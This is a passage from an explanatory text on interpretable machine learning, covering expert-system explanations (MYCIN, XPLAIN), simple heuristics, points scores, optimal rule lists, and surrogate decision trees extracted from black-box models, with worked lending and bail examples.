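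Sometimes a good explanation had to leave out detail. MYCIN's Rule 500 divides the level of protein in the spinal fluid into five ranges and gives certainty factors for the types of meningitis in each. The expert's simpler version was to think of a viral infection when the level is below 40, and of a bacterial or fungal infection or tuberculosis when it is above 100. This version rests on a still simpler idea, that infection of the membranes stimulates protein production. A student could learn from both statements, though neither is enough to reproduce MYCIN's certainty factors.

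Clancey did not conclude that the rules should have contained the whole causal explanation. Doctors can seldom confirm each step by which an organism reached the brain, and a student who reasoned through them all for every patient would be slow. Experts mostly go straight from observations to likely diagnoses, and reason about causes when a case is odd or when they want to check that everything fits. When a form of meningitis from California's San Joaquin Valley appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not been to the valley, the usual associations failed. Someone who knew how the disease spreads could work out that unusual winds had carried the organisms there.

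### Keeping the reasons

Clancey's remedy was to rebuild MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which keeps the strategy separate from the medical facts. One of its strategic rules is "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." The program applies this rule to bacterial meningitis by looking up which organisms its medical facts list as unusual causes. A student can then learn the strategy in general terms and see it applied to a particular case. The rebuilding took many hours of consultation with the original authors to work out what their rules were for. NEOMYCIN still lacked the causal knowledge needed to justify its medical rules.

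William Swartout, at MIT, worked on that part of the problem with a different program, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which recommended doses of a heart drug that is poisonous at doses not far above the useful ones. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask him questions aloud. Some asked how it had calculated a figure, which it could answer by translating its own code into English. It could not answer others, such as "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" The patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis, but the code contained only the instruction to reduce the dose, not the reason for it. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares this to following a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

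The programmers had known the reasons when they wrote the advisor, so Swartout had a computer write it and record the reasons. His system, XPLAIN, starts with medical facts and principles for acting on them. One fact is that low blood potassium, high calcium and digitalis can each make other parts of the heart take over from its natural pacemaker, which may lead to a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. One principle is that if a drug and a patient's condition can both cause the same danger, the patient should get less of the drug.

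XPLAIN begins with the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into smaller goals. When it reaches the goal of anticipating poisoning, it applies the principle above by searching the facts for conditions that fit. Low potassium and high calcium both fit, so for each condition it writes an instruction to reduce the dose. It continues until it has a working program, and it stores the principle and the facts behind each step.

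When the old advisor asked for the patient's calcium level and the doctor typed "why?", it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. The version that XPLAIN wrote explains what calcium and digitalis each do to the heart and concludes that it should lower the dose if calcium is high. It also leaves out bookkeeping. The old advisor's account of one check included moving a condition from one internal list to another, which was accurate but of no use to a doctor.

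Having to supply reasons also exposed a mistake. The old advisor treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as something that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis, and multiplied the dose by 0.67. XPLAIN applies several reductions in turn only if the facts show that their effects are additive, and myxedema did not meet this condition. Swartout's group checked the medical literature and found that the disease slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so it belonged in a different part of the calculation. A trace of the old program would have shown the reduction, but not that the reasoning behind it was wrong.

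XPLAIN's justifications also had gaps. Its developers had to supply the numerical constants, so it could justify lowering the dose for high calcium but not the specific factor of 0.8. They had also entered the medical facts, and an error there would have produced a fluent justification for bad advice. Swartout rebuilt major parts of the advisor but not all of it. He printed the new explanations alongside the old ones but did not test whether they helped doctors judge the advice, which modern studies of comprehension try to do.

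In the 1970s the MYCIN group thought of justifications for rules as objective documentation of why the rules were correct. By 1993 Clancey preferred to call them "post-hoc design rationales". They help people understand why someone wrote a rule and help them improve it, but they do not prove it correct.

### The human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, argues in *The Creative Computer* (1984) that people can understand a program only if it needs no more calculation than they can follow and no more memory than they can hold. He calls this range the "human window". It is narrow, since by his figures people make about 18 mental discriminations a second and keep about seven items in short-term memory.

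His main evidence came from a chess ending in which one side has a king and queen and the other a king and rook. Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories had used a computer to find the best move in each of the roughly four million possible positions and store the results in a table. The side with the queen can win from nearly every position, and chess masters expect to do so against anyone. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Thompson invited two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to play the side with the queen against the table. They repeatedly failed to win, although every position they faced was winnable.

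Players learn never to separate the king and rook in this ending, but the table's moves repeatedly separated them because that delayed defeat longest. Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy behind these moves. The only explanation they could get from Thompson or the program was that the move was in the table.

Each entry in the table is in effect a short rule of the form "if the pieces stand here, move this one there." Anyone can read the rule, the program follows it exactly, and it is correct. Like the tetracycline rule, the four million rules in the table omit the reasons for their advice, but here no physician can supply them. By contrast, a program that searches ahead could justify its move completely by printing every line of play it considered, but the printout might run to millions of positions.

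The Toronto games show that experts can lose to a table of perfect moves without learning anything from it. They do not show that a program built from human concepts would have done better, since nobody gave the two masters one to try. Michie thought that rule-based expert systems were a start, and praised MYCIN for being able to answer the question "How did you work that out?", which it did well. Its individual rules were well within the human window, but Clancey's students still could not learn from them, so making rules small enough to follow is not sufficient.

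*Machine Intelligibility and the Duality Principle* (1996) later proposed giving a program two layers, one to do the work and a readable one that people could question while it ran. This frees the working layer from human limits, but someone then has to make sure that the two layers agree. Michie had earlier argued that the working program itself must stay within those limits, even if it performed somewhat worse. He thought this was acceptable because machines were getting cheaper relative to people.

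## Letting a short rule make the decision

Michie expected a program that people can follow to perform somewhat worse than one they cannot follow. Psychologists and statisticians have since measured this loss by comparing how well short rules and complex models predict the same outcomes. The loss is often small, and in some settings the short rule predicts better. In these tests the rule itself makes the decision, so the main question is how often it is right.

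### Tallying, take-the-best and fast-and-frugal trees

Tallying means counting the points in favour of something and giving each the same weight. *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics* (Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer, 2022) illustrates it with the "Keys to the White House", the historian Allan Lichtman's model of US presidential elections. The model has 13 true-or-false questions, mostly about the record of the party in office, such as whether the economy has grown and whether the government has avoided scandal. If at least eight answers favour that party, the model predicts that it will win. A party with nine favourable answers would therefore still be predicted to win if it lost one to a scandal, but not if it lost another to a recession.

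Lichtman based the questions on the elections from 1860 to 1980 and fixed them in 1984. In 2016 the model predicted that Donald Trump would win, when almost all forecasters expected Hillary Clinton to. Wang and colleagues count nine correct predictions in the ten elections up to 2020, while Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, count ten. The difference is presumably the election of 2000, when Lichtman picked Al Gore, who won the popular vote but not the presidency. In 2024 Lichtman wrongly predicted that Kamala Harris would beat Trump. Nine out of eleven is a good record, but someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 3% of the time, and so many people forecast elections that some could match it by luck. Applying the rule also takes more judgement than its arithmetic suggests, since one question is whether a candidate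 is charismatic.

Take-the-best is a rule for deciding which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It uses a list of cues, ordered by how often each is right when the two things differ on it. Suppose that exactly one city in each of 50 pairs has a team in the top football league, and that it is the larger city in 40 of those pairs. The validity of this cue is 40/50, or 0.8. To compare two new cities, a person starts with the most valid cue, perhaps whether either is the national capital. If neither is, the person moves on to football. If just one has a top team, the person picks that city and stops, without checking cues such as universities or airports.

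Often, the ignored cues could not have changed the answer. Suppose a linear model gives five yes-or-no cues the weights 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The last four add up to 15/16, so they can never outweigh the first, and the weighted sum always favours the same city as take-the-best. The two methods must also agree when one city is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. Wang and colleagues cite Özgür Şimşek's analysis of 51 real data sets, in half of which more than 90% of comparisons met one of three such conditions.

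Take-the-best can match a linear model and sometimes does better. The usual explanation for its doing better splits prediction error into bias, which is how far a method is off on average, and variance, which is how much its predictions change with the sample of past cases used to fit it. A regression has to estimate a weight for every cue, and with few cases those weights are unreliable. Take-the-best only has to get the order of the cues roughly right. In a test on 20 real tasks, it predicted more accurately on average than multiple regression, and its lead was larger when there were fewer cases per cue. With enough data, regression overtakes it.

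A fast-and-frugal tree sorts cases into two groups. It has one exit after each question and two after the last. Lee Green and David Mehr developed one for emergency doctors in Michigan, who had to decide which patients with a suspected heart attack should go to the coronary care unit:

1. Does the electrocardiogram show a change in what doctors call the ST segment? If so, send the patient to coronary care.
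2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, assign an ordinary bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any of a short list of other warning signs? If so, coronary care; if not, an ordinary bed.

Green and Mehr reported that the tree predicted heart attacks better than either the doctors' judgement or logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability.

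The exits determine which mistakes a tree tends to make. With three questions in a fixed order, the exits can be arranged in four ways. If both early exits lead to coronary care, the tree misses few heart attacks but sends many people to the unit who don't need it. If both lead to an ordinary bed, it misses more heart attacks but sends fewer people to the unit unnecessarily. The designer therefore has to decide which mistake is worse. In simulations that Wang and colleagues describe, trees with suitable exits outperformed models designed to find the best cut-off until those models had about 500 cases to learn from.

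### Psychological AI and the flu

In *Psychological AI*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2023) revives Simon's original programme of giving computers the heuristics that people use, but argues that Simon chose the wrong kind of problem for it. Simon chose chess, which has fixed rules, and Deep Blue won by calculating, not by imitating masters. Under Gigerenzer's stable-world principle, complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. Human heuristics evolved to deal with uncertainty, where the future can differ from the past in unforeseen ways.

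He gives the example of a parent choosing whether a child should swim in the river or climb trees. Among hundreds of local children, one has had an accident in the river and a dozen have fallen from trees. Yesterday, a crocodile ate a neighbour's child in the river. One more accident hardly changes the totals, but the parent should keep the child out of the water because the river has probably changed.

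Gigerenzer also claims that simplicity brings transparency. *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) defines a model as transparent to a group of people if they can understand, memorise, teach and apply it. By this definition, the same regression may be transparent to statisticians but not to doctors. Gigerenzer recommends starting with a simple algorithm that people can understand, and using a complex one only if it is substantially more accurate.

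His main evidence is a comparison with Google Flu Trends. Google's engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and combined them to estimate the proportion of visits to American doctors that were for flu. The model missed the swine flu of 2009, which began in spring, because flu was a winter illness in its training data. The engineers then increased the number of variables to about 160. From August 2011 to September 2013, the new version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, and *The Parable of Google Flu* cites a report in *Nature* that its estimate was more than double the official figure. Google closed the service in 2015.

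Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's predictions with those of the *recency heuristic*, which predicts that this week's proportion will equal last week's. They checked both against the weekly reports of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for every week for which Google's predictions exist, from 18 March 2007 to 9 August 2015. The main measure was the mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and report in either direction. It was 0.20 percentage points for the heuristic and 0.38 for Google. As a share of the CDC figure, the errors were 9% and 20%.

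The CDC revises its reports, so a forecaster at the time would have had less accurate figures. When the team repeated the test with first-release figures, where these existed, the heuristic's error rose to 0.27 points and Google's to 0.42. A regression on last week's figure did about as well as the heuristic in the main test and slightly better in the repeat, with an error of 0.24 points.

Google's model clearly failed a very easy test. But the heuristic starts from the latest official figure, whereas Google set out to estimate flu from searches, so the two differ in the information they use as well as in simplicity. The heuristic is also less useful for longer forecasts. In a later study that Gigerenzer describes, no model beat it one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network predicted best three or four weeks ahead.

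Short rules have done well in other unstable settings. Managers at an airline and a clothing firm assumed that a customer who had bought nothing for nine months would not return. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that this rule was wrong about 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing firm's, against 27% and 25% for a standard statistical model. At an online CD shop, the two methods were equally accurate. These results fit the stable-world principle, but the principle includes no measure of stability, so it is hard to tell in advance which method will be more accurate.

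### Turning a regression into a points score

*Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for producing short rules from data, called select, regress and round. An analyst first selects a few facts, adding at each step the one that most improves the fit. Next, a logistic regression gives each selected fact a weight. Finally, the analyst rescales the weights so that the largest is, say, 3 or −3, and rounds them to whole numbers.

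Suppose the hypothetical lender uses this method to predict default and selects three facts. The largest weight is 1.8, so the lender multiplies every weight by 3/1.8, which makes the largest weight 3.

| Fact | Regression weight | Rescaled | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more missed payments | 1.8 | 3.00 | 3 |
| More than 90% of the credit limit in use | 1.1 | 1.83 | 2 |
| More than five years in the same job | −0.7 | −1.17 | −1 |

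Suppose the lender declines anyone who scores three points or more. An applicant with two missed payments (3 points), 95% of the limit in use (2 points) and ten years in the same job (−1 point) scores 4 and is turned down. With only half the limit in use, the same person scores 2 and gets the loan.

Jung and colleagues tested the recipe in 22 domains, made up of 21 public data sets, on subjects such as heart disease, credit cards and poisonous mushrooms, and a large study of bail. On the public data they measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which the outcome occurred than to one in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. (It is not the precision-recall measure from the loan-default study described earlier.)

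Rules with at most five facts and points from −3 to 3 had an average AUC of 0.87 on cases not used to build them. That was about the same as logistic regression with all the available facts, 20 on average. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, reached 0.92. Out of every hundred pairs of cases with different outcomes, the rules put 13 in the wrong order and the forest 8. That gap could matter a great deal in cancer screening but very little in a mailing campaign. The team had left out tasks that a person could not plausibly learn from the given facts, which favours short rules.

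### The bail study

When American police arrest someone, a judge soon decides whether to release the person until trial or to set bail, which many defendants cannot afford. In the jurisdiction that Jung and colleagues studied, the only legally relevant question was whether the defendant would return to court. The team had records of 165,000 non-violent cases from 2010 to 2015, each with 64 facts about the charge and the defendant.

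The team's first rule used five facts. It gave defendants with unstable housing three risk points and scored defendants differently depending on their type of defence lawyer. The team warned that courts might find such factors unacceptable, because counting unstable housing could harm poorer defendants. The rule was short enough for people to see this problem, and after talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, the team kept only age and earlier failures to appear in court.

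| Age | Points | Earlier failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31 to 50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

The rule releases anyone who scores below 3.5. A 25-year-old with a clean record scores 2 and is released. With one earlier failure to appear in court, the same person scores 4 and faces bail. A 40-year-old with one failure scores 3 and is released.

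Counting the people the rule would release is easy, but finding out how many of them would miss court is harder. Nobody knows what a person would have done if the judge had released them instead of setting bail, so the team used estimates from a regression for those cases. Suppose the rule would release five people. The judge released three of them, one of whom missed court, and set bail for the other two. If the estimated chances that those two would have missed court are 30% and 20%, the estimated rate for all five is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.2)/5, or 30%. The team built the rule on one third of the cases, fitted the regression on another third and evaluated the rule on the last third.

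The estimates assume that released and detained defendants with the same recorded facts are alike. They may not be, since a judge can notice in the courtroom that someone seems likely to run. To check this, Jung and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for each judge. Some judges agreed with the rule in nearly 80% of cases, so most of their outcomes were observed, not estimated. The rate of missed court dates stayed at about 12% to 14%. Jung and colleagues also calculated that an unrecorded trait that doubled a defendant's odds of release and either doubled or halved the odds of missing court would typically move the estimate by only half a percentage point. A trait that tripled the odds would move it by about one point.

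The judges had released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants missed court. The rule would have released 79%, with an estimated 13.0% missing court. The rule performed almost identically to a random forest that used all 64 facts. The judges did worse partly because they were inconsistent. Some released more than 90% of defendants, and others released only half. Nobody applied the rule in court, however, and judges who can override a rule may not follow it consistently, which would reduce the benefit.

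### Why rounding costs so little

Replacing a weight of 1.83 with 2 shifts everyone's score slightly. This changes the order of two people only if their scores were close to begin with, and most pairs that a good model ranks correctly are not close. Jung and colleagues turn this intuition into a formula. They treat the short rule's score as the full model's score plus random noise, and assume that scores follow a bell curve among people with the outcome and another, equally wide, among people without it. Then

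AUC of the rule = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model) / √(1 + γ) ),

where γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of scores within each group, and Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into the proportion lying below it.

If the full model's AUC is 0.90 and the noise has half the variance of the scores (γ = 0.5), the rule's AUC is still 0.85. Across the 21 data sets, the average γ for five-fact rules was 0.22, which would reduce an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.88. This reduction reflects both dropping facts and rounding. Rounding alone, to points from −3 to 3, lowered AUC by less than one percentage point.

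The full model in this calculation is a weighted sum, so the formula explains why a points score comes close to a regression. It doesn't explain how a score could match a random forest, which can also use combinations of facts. On average, the scores did not match the random forest.

### Searching for the best possible rule

Select, regress and round gives a good rule quickly, but there may be a better one. Other methods search for the best rule of a given form and can prove they have found it. This search is hard because there are so many candidates. With 100 possible conditions, there are about nine billion ordered lists of five.

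CORELS, a method by Elaine Angelino, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, finds the best rule list without checking most of the possible ones. It scores each list by adding its errors on past cases to a penalty for every line, so lower scores are better. Suppose there are 1,000 past loans, each error adds 1 to the score, and each line adds 10. The best list so far has three lines and 120 errors, for a score of 150. The program then reaches lists that begin "if less than 20% of the limit is in use, approve". If that line approves 145 people who defaulted, it already scores 155. Later lines cannot undo those errors, so the program discards every list with that beginning. Once it has examined or discarded every list, the best one it has found provably has the lowest possible score.

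SLIM, which Berk Ustun and Rudin developed, does something similar for points scores. It chooses whole-number points to minimise errors plus a penalty for each fact used. A general-purpose solver first drops the requirement that the points be whole numbers, which makes the problem easier and gives a lower limit on the total of errors and penalties. It then splits the problem, for example into scores that give missed payments at most two points and those that give them at least three, and discards any branch that cannot beat the best score found so far.

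The proof covers only the past cases and the chosen form of rule, so a list that is optimal on 1,000 old loans may not be the best for new ones. Proving that a rule is optimal can also take a long time. Jung and colleagues gave SLIM up to six hours per model, and it reached a proven optimum on seven of the 21 data sets. Its average accuracy was 86%, the same as that of select, regress and round, and the two methods had nearly identical accuracy even on those seven.

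### Rudin's case for replacing the black box

Rudin wants lenders, courts and hospitals to use such models for important decisions instead of explaining black boxes, because the explanations can be wrong about the model. She also argues that black boxes are usually unnecessary when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or income. One of her examples is a list that CORELS found for predicting new arrests. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. Anyone can see that it treats men and women differently and object to that, and a defendant can check whether the court counted the offences correctly.

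She gives a general reason to expect such rules to exist. For many data sets, many different models are almost equally accurate, and if the set of good models is large and varied enough, it will often contain a simple one. For example, in the ten loan applications at the start, the one-line rule about credit use was exactly as accurate as the lender's model. Psychologists have also noticed that several quite different strategies reach nearly the same accuracy, which makes it hard to say which is best. Wang and colleagues call this pattern a "flat maximum".

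By this argument, a simple model is likely but not guaranteed. If an outcome depends on a complicated combination of facts, thousands of accurate models may all contain that combination and all be unreadable. So whether a black box is necessary has to be tested for each kind of data.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, September 2026) compares four kinds of black box, including random forests and neural networks, with an additive spline model. The spline model draws a curve for each fact, showing how the risk changes as that fact does, and adds up the values. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917 and the spline model 0.900, so the spline model wrongly ordered 17 more pairs in every thousand. It is also much more complex than a points score. One of the data sets has 57 facts, and few people could take in 57 curves. The black boxes' average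 also hides how well the best of them did.

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that their results lean against Rudin. They also built predictors from the black boxes' explanations alone, and the best of these reached 0.895, almost as good as the spline model. They think an organisation can therefore keep the more accurate black box and lose little by explaining it. But they also say that the black box's remaining advantage comes from interactions between facts, which explanations of this type cannot show. The spline model's curves, by contrast, are the whole model. A lender must therefore choose between a small gain in accuracy and a complete account of every decision. Selbæk and Hammer accept that their results cannot settle this choice, because it also depends on whether people can check and contest decisions.

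### Passing the hard cases on

A lender can use different kinds of model for different applicants. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, November 2026) describes trees that decide the easy cases and pass the rest to a black box. Anyone can read the path a case takes through the tree, so even when a case is passed on, the reason is clear.

One simple method grows an ordinary decision tree, then chooses at each endpoint whether the tree should decide or refer cases to the black box. Suppose 100 past applicants reached one endpoint. The best single decision for all of them would be wrong 30 times, while the black box was wrong 12 times. The designer also adds a penalty for each referral, say a tenth of an error. Referring all 100 then gives a total of 12 + 10 = 22, which is less than 30, so the tree refers them. At another endpoint, also with 100 applicants,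 the tree is wrong 8 times and the black box 3 times. Referral would give a total of 3 + 10 = 13, so the tree decides. With a higher penalty, the tree refers fewer cases.

This method averaged 85.4% accuracy over 15 data sets when the tree had to decide at least a quarter of cases, and 83.9% when it had to decide at least three quarters. Two methods that take the black box into account while growing the tree are more elaborate but did no better overall. Schwartz and colleagues proved that these methods can have only a limited advantage if the black box is about equally reliable for all kinds of cases.

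This makes it less necessary to choose between Rudin's position and its opposite, since most people can get a decision with a complete and true reason, and accuracy falls by a point or two. But the benefit is uneven, because the tree refers the cases that are hard to decide, and the people in those cases may have the most reason to want an explanation.

### Where short rules fail

Short rules need facts that are informative on their own, and even tidy data can lack them. One of the public data sets lists the positions of three chess pieces, a white king and rook and a black king, and the task is to predict whether White can win. The position of one piece is of little use without the others, and Jung and colleagues found that every model based on a weighted sum did poorly, whether or not the weights were rounded.

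No rule about five pixels can recognise a bird in a photograph. A photograph may have a million pixels, and moving the camera slightly changes most of them without changing what the picture shows. Jung and colleagues excluded pixel data from their test for this reason, so their good average results don't show how well short rules work on images.

Free text causes similar trouble. "I have never missed a payment" and "I have often missed a payment" differ by one word, and a tally that takes a point off for "missed" treats them alike. Adding a line for "never missed" fixes only that wording, and applicants can say the same thing in many other ways. A short rule can use an applicant's letter only after a person or a language model has extracted facts from it, such as the number of missed payments.

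Schwartz and colleagues tried this two-step approach on photographs of 200 species of bird. A neural network first judged whether each of 112 features that people can name was present, and a tree with at most eight questions then used those answers to identify the species. The tree decided 57% of the images and referred the rest to a second network. The whole system matched the accuracy of a standard one that used about 60,000 weights in place of the tree. For the images the tree decided, the path through it fully explains how the features led to the species, but not how the first network found those features in the pixels.

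## Extracting a short rule from a complex model

A lender that decides to keep its complex model can still fit a short rule to it. The methods in the previous section work almost unchanged, except that the rule has to reproduce the model's decisions instead of predicting what borrowers will do. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs, such as past applications or invented ones that resemble them.
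2. Run the complex model on each input and record its decision.
3. Set some of these cases aside, and fit a small tree or set of rules to the rest.
4. Compare the rule's decisions with the model's on the cases set aside. The share that match is the rule's fidelity.

Applicant 8 in the opening example repaid, but the model declined the application, so the extracted rule should answer "decline". The model's decisions are also much easier to collect than outcomes. A lender may wait years to see whether a borrower repays, but it can run the model in a moment, even on hypothetical applicants.

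The last step needs new cases because a rule can match the model by luck on the cases used to fit it. If a rule matches the model on 270 of 300 new applications, its fidelity for applications of that kind is 90%, give or take about three percentage points.

### The applicant on whom rule and model part

Ten cases are too few for a real test, but they are enough to show how the fitting works. To find the best one-question rule, a program tries each fact with each cut-off and counts the matches.

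| Decline if there are... | Matches with the model | Applicants on whom they differ |
|---|---|---|
| one or more missed payments | 9 of 10 | 5 |
| two or more missed payments | 9 of 10 | 6 |
| three or more missed payments | 7 of 10 | 6, 7 and 8 |
| charges on more than 75% of the credit limit | 10 of 10 | none |

No rule based on missed payments alone can match all ten decisions. Applicants 5 and 6 each missed one payment, and the model approved one and declined the other.

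In the opening example, the network uses account balances and ignores missed payments, so the original rule uses the wrong fact. The lender can find signs of this without looking inside the network, by running it on altered copies of applicant 6's file. The decision stays the same whether the file shows no missed payments, one or three, but it might change if credit use fell from 95% to 70%. Patching the rule instead by adding "or if there is one missed payment and more than 90% of the limit is in use" would raise its fidelity to 100% on these ten cases, but it would also hide the only sign of the mistake.

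A rule's average fidelity can also hide differences between its approvals and its refusals. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning about decision trees, records a separate fidelity for each endpoint of a tree fitted to a black box. The two-missed-payments rule declines four applicants, and the model declines all four. The rule approves six, and the model approves five of them, or 83%. An applicant whom the rule approves therefore has less reason to rely on it than the overall 90% suggests.

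### TREPAN

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described TREPAN, an early program for explaining whole models. TREPAN treats a neural network as a black box and fits a decision tree to its outputs.

Ordinary tree-fitting programs divide their data at every question, so they choose the questions near the bottom of a tree based on very few cases. TREPAN avoids this by inventing more cases. If a branch contains only applicants with two or more missed payments, the program generates random applicants who meet that condition and runs the network on them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. It draws each value separately from the range seen in the training data, so some invented applicants may be implausible, such as a 19-year-old with twenty years in the same job.

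TREPAN adds each new question where it could most improve the tree's fidelity, meaning its agreement with the network. It scores each endpoint by multiplying the share of cases that arrive there by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree. An endpoint that receives 10% of cases, with disagreement on half of them, scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends it before one that receives 40% with disagreement on a tenth, which scores 0.04. A question can take the form "are at least two of these three things true?", which would otherwise require several questions. Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 questions.

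They tested TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising two kinds of DNA sequence, and classifying members of Congress by their votes. For comparison, they also fitted trees directly to the data with C4.5, a standard program.

| Problem | Network's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity | Questions, TREPAN | Questions, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
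| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four problems, though the difference on promoters could be due to chance. This is surprising because the TREPAN trees were fitted to a network's predictions, while the C4.5 trees were fitted to the labels in the data. A likely reason is that the network had already smoothed out some of the noise in the data and could label as many new cases as TREPAN needed.

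This benefit is not guaranteed. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear formula closely matched a neural network's predictions of medical insurance costs, scoring 0.92 where 1 is a perfect match, but it predicted the actual costs less well.

Craven and Shavlik used the size of the trees to judge how comprehensible they were and did not test them on people. Counting questions also understates the complexity of TREPAN's trees, because one question can list several conditions. The ten questions in the average protein-coding tree contained 36 conditions, which is far fewer than 155 but still a lot to take in.

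### Why a simple idea can need a large tree

Most trees test one fact at a time, and some very simple ideas can't easily be expressed that way. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, give the example of a boundary where two quantities are equal. A tree can learn this boundary only by "shattering" it into many if-then rules, which they consider as uninformative to a person as the weights in a neural network.

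Suppose a model approves a loan whenever income exceeds debt, and that each can be £10,000, £20,000, £30,000 or £40,000.

| | Income £10,000 | Income £20,000 | Income £30,000 | Income £40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Debt £40,000** | decline | decline | decline | decline |
| **Debt £30,000** | decline | decline | decline | approve |
| **Debt £20,000** | decline | decline | approve | approve |
| **Debt £10,000** | decline | approve | approve | approve |

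A tree that reproduces this grid exactly looks like a staircase:

1. Is income £10,000? If so, decline.
2. If not, is debt £10,000? If so, approve.
3. If not, is income £20,000? If so, decline.
4. If not, is debt £20,000? If so, approve.
5. If not, is income £30,000? If so, decline.
6. If not, is debt £30,000? If so, approve; otherwise decline.

No exact tree of this kind can be smaller. Each endpoint covers a rectangular block of the grid, and any block containing two squares where income equals debt also contains an approved square where income is higher. The four squares where income equals debt therefore need separate endpoints. By the same reasoning, the three approved squares next to them need three more, and a tree with seven endpoints has six questions. With ten levels of income and debt, the tree needs 18 questions, and with a hundred levels it needs 198.

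If the lender adds income minus debt as a new fact, one question is enough at any scale: is the difference above zero? But someone has to think of adding it, and with forty facts about each applicant there are 780 pairs to subtract, many of which would give meaningless differences. A program can also search for slanted boundaries itself. *Machine Learning Powered Feasible Path Framework with Adaptive Sampling for Black-box Optimization* (2025) notes that early trees split on one variable at a time, while recent ones can split on a weighted sum of several. Such a split helps the reader if the sum is "income minus debt", but not if it combines thirty facts with odd weights.

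Surrogate methods generally assume that a tree or a linear formula is explainable, as Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) point out in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*. They propose a test instead, in which someone must state what each part of a model does and how the parts combine, and support every statement with evidence that the intended audience accepts. Each line of the staircase is easy to explain on its own, but a reader needs to know that together the six lines approve anyone whose income exceeds their debt.

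### Choosing between size and fidelity

A lender that can use only income and debt as separate facts may prefer a smaller tree that is sometimes wrong. On the sixteen squares, the best possible results are:

| Questions | Squares on which the tree matches the model |
|---|---|
| 0 (decline everyone) | 10 |
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 15 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 16 |

The two-question tree approves people with an income of at least £30,000 and a debt of at most £20,000. Adding a third question does not improve fidelity, and neither does adding a fifth. The other five rows are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that the lender cannot improve either size or fidelity without worsening the other.

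Finding the best tree is hard on larger problems. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes that the task is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves it quickly in every case. Most programs therefore use a heuristic, typically picking the question that looks best at each step, though exact methods have improved.

*Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) presents ALPO, a program that returns a set of trees for the user to choose from. ALPO scores each tree for fidelity and readability. Smaller trees always score higher for readability, and among trees of the same size, the score favours those that use facts the user has marked as easy to explain. ALPO first builds many trees question by question, spending more time on promising beginnings. A logic solver then searches near each resulting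 tree for a slightly better one, and either finds one or proves that none exists within a set margin.

An older tool computed the complete set of best trees for two small problems within twenty minutes, and ALPO's first stage found eight of the twelve. On two larger problems, the older tool produced nothing in that time. ALPO produced at least four trees for each and proved that two of them could not be improved within the margin.

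But the proofs cover only the sampled cases. In a problem about a taxiing aircraft, the solver replaced a tree of fidelity 0.916 with an equally readable one of fidelity 0.918. The sample contained about 435 cases, so the better tree matched the black box on just one more. The statistical guarantee for unsampled cases is loose. It places a tree's true fidelity within 25 percentage points of the estimate, with 90% confidence.

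*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes work by Vidal and Schiffer, who showed that a random forest can always be turned into a single decision tree that makes the same decision on every possible input. They find the smallest such tree, but even that may be too large to read. Checking whether a given tree matches a forest on every input is also much harder than checking whether two trees match.

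### Anchors

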